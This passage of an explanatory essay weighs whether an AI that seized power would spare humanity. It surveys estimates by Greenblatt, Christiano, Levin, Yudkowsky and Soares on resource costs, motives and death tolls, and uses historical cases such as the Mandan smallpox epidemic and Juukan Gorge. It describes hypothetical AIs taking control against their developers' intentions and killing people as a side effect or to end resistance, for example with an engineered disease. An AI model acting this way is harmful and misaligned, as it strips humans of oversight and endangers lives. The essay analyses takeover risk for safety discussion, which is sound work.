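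Only the first row matches the leave-alone scenario. In the second row, an AI could boil the oceans once everyone was indoors. An AI with only a faint wish for humans to survive would have strong reason to choose one of the options that use fewer resources. The removal of the Banabans is a precedent. The British authorities did not want them dead, but moving them to Rabi cost much less than leaving the phosphate under their villages.

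Paul Christiano had reached similar numbers in 2023, in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year." A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thought most societies would gladly spend more than that on many minor causes, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods who probably don't exist.

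### Who would want humans alive?

An AI might have a small motive to spare humans because it came to care about them somewhat in training, since humans appear throughout its training data. But Greenblatt warns that this could also give an AI other wishes about humans, including some that people would find as bad as death if the AI acted on them.

An AI might also spare humans because it expected something in return from someone else. If it spread through space, it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. More speculatively, it might take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. The other party might be aliens, or humans in another branch of the universe who had kept control of their AIs. An AI might also suspect that it was in a simulation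 run by someone who would reward kindness.

An indifferent AI would spare people only if others gave it something in return. Humanity would then depend on outsiders, as the Nauruans partly did on the United Nations, but nobody knows whether any aliens are within reach or whether they would give up anything for us.

Guesses about whether an AI would have a motive to spare humans vary widely. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive, from either source, at about 85 percent. A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the post considered the same list of motives and couldn't get above 10 to 15 percent. He gave about 1 percent to concern that the AI picked up in training, 1 percent to trade with humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens. He doubted that many aliens would miss humans in particular if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead.

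Even aliens who wanted humans might not pay for them to live normal lives on Earth. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that didn't know who its customers would be might do best to put everyone in storage, since it could then sell them either revived or frozen.

### When a small motive is not enough

Greenblatt lists several conditions under which a small motive to spare humans would fail. The AI might be impatient and care about a month's delay far more than the galaxies lost by waiting would suggest. It might also never get around to acting on such a low priority, as often happens in human organizations.

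Competition between AIs could do the most to increase what an AI would lose by sparing humans. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every year, and one pauses for a month to move people into shelters. It then has 2^(−1/12), or about 94 percent, as much industry as its rival, a relative loss of nearly 6 percent. That is almost four billion times the loss to a single AI with no competitors, which would give up about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its resources by pausing for a month. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He thought it less likely that an AI would kill us for our resources because it didn't care about us at all.

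Whether a small motive to spare humans is enough also depends on what "small" means. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could like having humans around but like a galaxy much more, and a year's delay would lose it roughly one galaxy if a few billion are within reach.

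Greenblatt replied that he meant a stronger kind of caring, in which the AI would spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive no matter how rich it became. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would not do this. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems is that kind of AI, so it would spare people only if it valued their region more than whatever it could build with an extra galaxy.

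People often set aside a little money for a cause without asking what else it could buy, so the behavior Greenblatt describes is familiar. But the habit may come from the way humans think about money, and another commenter argued that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI would have this habit, and the fact that sparing humans would take few resources cannot settle that.

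### Caring about something like humans

Soares replied to Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build its own improved version of us instead of leaving us as we are. People who want to preserve nature might similarly redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered, if they could. In *But why would the AI kill us?* itself, he says that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting its goals entirely right.

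Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from their book's online supplement. They suppose that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want." It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, when its training began. They offer these scenarios to illustrate how many ways there are to care slightly about people, not as predictions.

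Greenblatt asks what humans would do if they found aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet. He doubts we would do anything to them that they considered as bad as being killed. Respecting what existing creatures want seems to him a fairly natural way to care about them, though not a guaranteed one.

Most of the examples on Yudkowsky and Soares's page are better evidence against a good future than against survival. People stuck with the values of the 2020s, for instance, would still be alive. But in every example the AI decides what to do with people, so none of them are left alone. It interferes because it cares slightly about them, much as the agent in the Bit Universe rearranged the region it valued.

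### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt's overall figures assume a takeover, in which AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

He starts with the 85 percent chance that an AI has at least a small motive to spare humans. He thinks the motive would not be enough in about a fifth of those cases, which leaves about a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that it exists and is enough. He then allows for AIs that care a good deal about people and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This lowers the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity to about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

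People could die for other reasons as well. Greenblatt estimates a 4 percent chance that humans go extinct because the AIs actively want them dead or changed beyond recognition. The takeover itself might kill many people, for example if the AIs released a disease to stop humans from fighting back. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

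Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings it to about half of humanity. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, and he doesn't count an upload as a death if the person would accept it after thinking it over.

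In a later comment, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic. He put the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity at about 35 percent, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares are still much more pessimistic than he is. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, but don't give a number.

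John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI forecasts, objected in 2026 that Greenblatt's middle outcomes are implausible because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back rather than die as a side effect. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. Levin therefore expects either very few deaths or almost total extinction. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

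Levin gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These probabilities are not conditional on a takeover, so the figure to compare with Greenblatt's 50 percent is Levin's estimate that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people. That estimate is consistent with his other figures if every takeover falls into the first two groups and the AI kills about half of humanity in the second, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89.

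What happened in Tierra del Fuego supports Levin's claim that resistance can turn indifference into killing. Ranchers there treated the Selk'nam as a threat because they hunted the ranchers' sheep. The analogy with airliners is weaker, because everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, while people live in many places. Colonial history also includes many intermediate outcomes, such as the Congo's.

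Levin's argument also applies best to an AI that people could seriously threaten. An unconstrained AI might not need to exterminate anyone to end human resistance, because it could guard people using very few resources, as a commenter told Soares. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to guard people rather than kill them unless someone was paying to keep them alive or guarding them took fewer resources than killing them.

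### When companies could have spared people cheaply

Nobody has counted how often companies accepted a small cost to spare people when nothing forced them to. A count would be difficult because a company that decides against a harmful project may leave no public record of the decision. But two fur-trading companies faced a similar choice during the same epidemic and chose differently.

In the spring of 1837, a deckhand fell ill with smallpox on the *St. Peter's*, a steamboat taking supplies up the Missouri River for the American Fur Company. The captain may not have recognized the disease at first, but he kept going as more people on board fell ill. The boat reached the Mandan villages, in what is now North Dakota, in June. There were at least 1,600 Mandan that summer, and only about 130 were alive by the end of the year. Thousands of people in neighboring nations also died.

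That autumn, news of the epidemic reached William Todd, a surgeon who ran a trading post at Fort Pelly, in what is now Saskatchewan. His employer, the Hudson's Bay Company, had a monopoly by royal charter on trade across much of what is now Canada. Todd vaccinated the Cree who came to the post and taught some of them to vaccinate others, and traders carried vaccine to other posts. Where it arrived in time, it saved many lives. No law required any of this, although the company bought its furs from the people Todd was vaccinating.

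In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto, with a government permit, blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron mine. People had used one of them as long as 46,000 years ago, and the land's traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, considered the site sacred. Rio Tinto later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had considered four plans, three of which would have avoided the shelters. It chose the fourth to reach about 8 million metric tons of ore, worth around A$135 million. It shipped about 330 million tons from the region that year, so sparing the shelters would have meant giving up about nine days' worth of ore.

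The public and many of Rio Tinto's investors were furious, and the chief executive and two other senior managers lost their jobs. Mining executives elsewhere now have a personal reason to choose the other plan. They would not have that reason if the public did not care or if nobody could dismiss them.

When companies did show restraint, humans made the decision. Todd was a doctor who knew some of the people he vaccinated, and executives and their families read newspapers. An indifferent AI wouldn't care about people and, if it were also unconstrained, would have no public to fear. Cases of restraint are therefore weak evidence that it would give up even a little to spare humans. The *St. Peter's* is better evidence that it wouldn't, because the captain didn't stop even though he was human, his company made money from trading with the Mandan, and stopping would probably have meant a delay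 of a few weeks.
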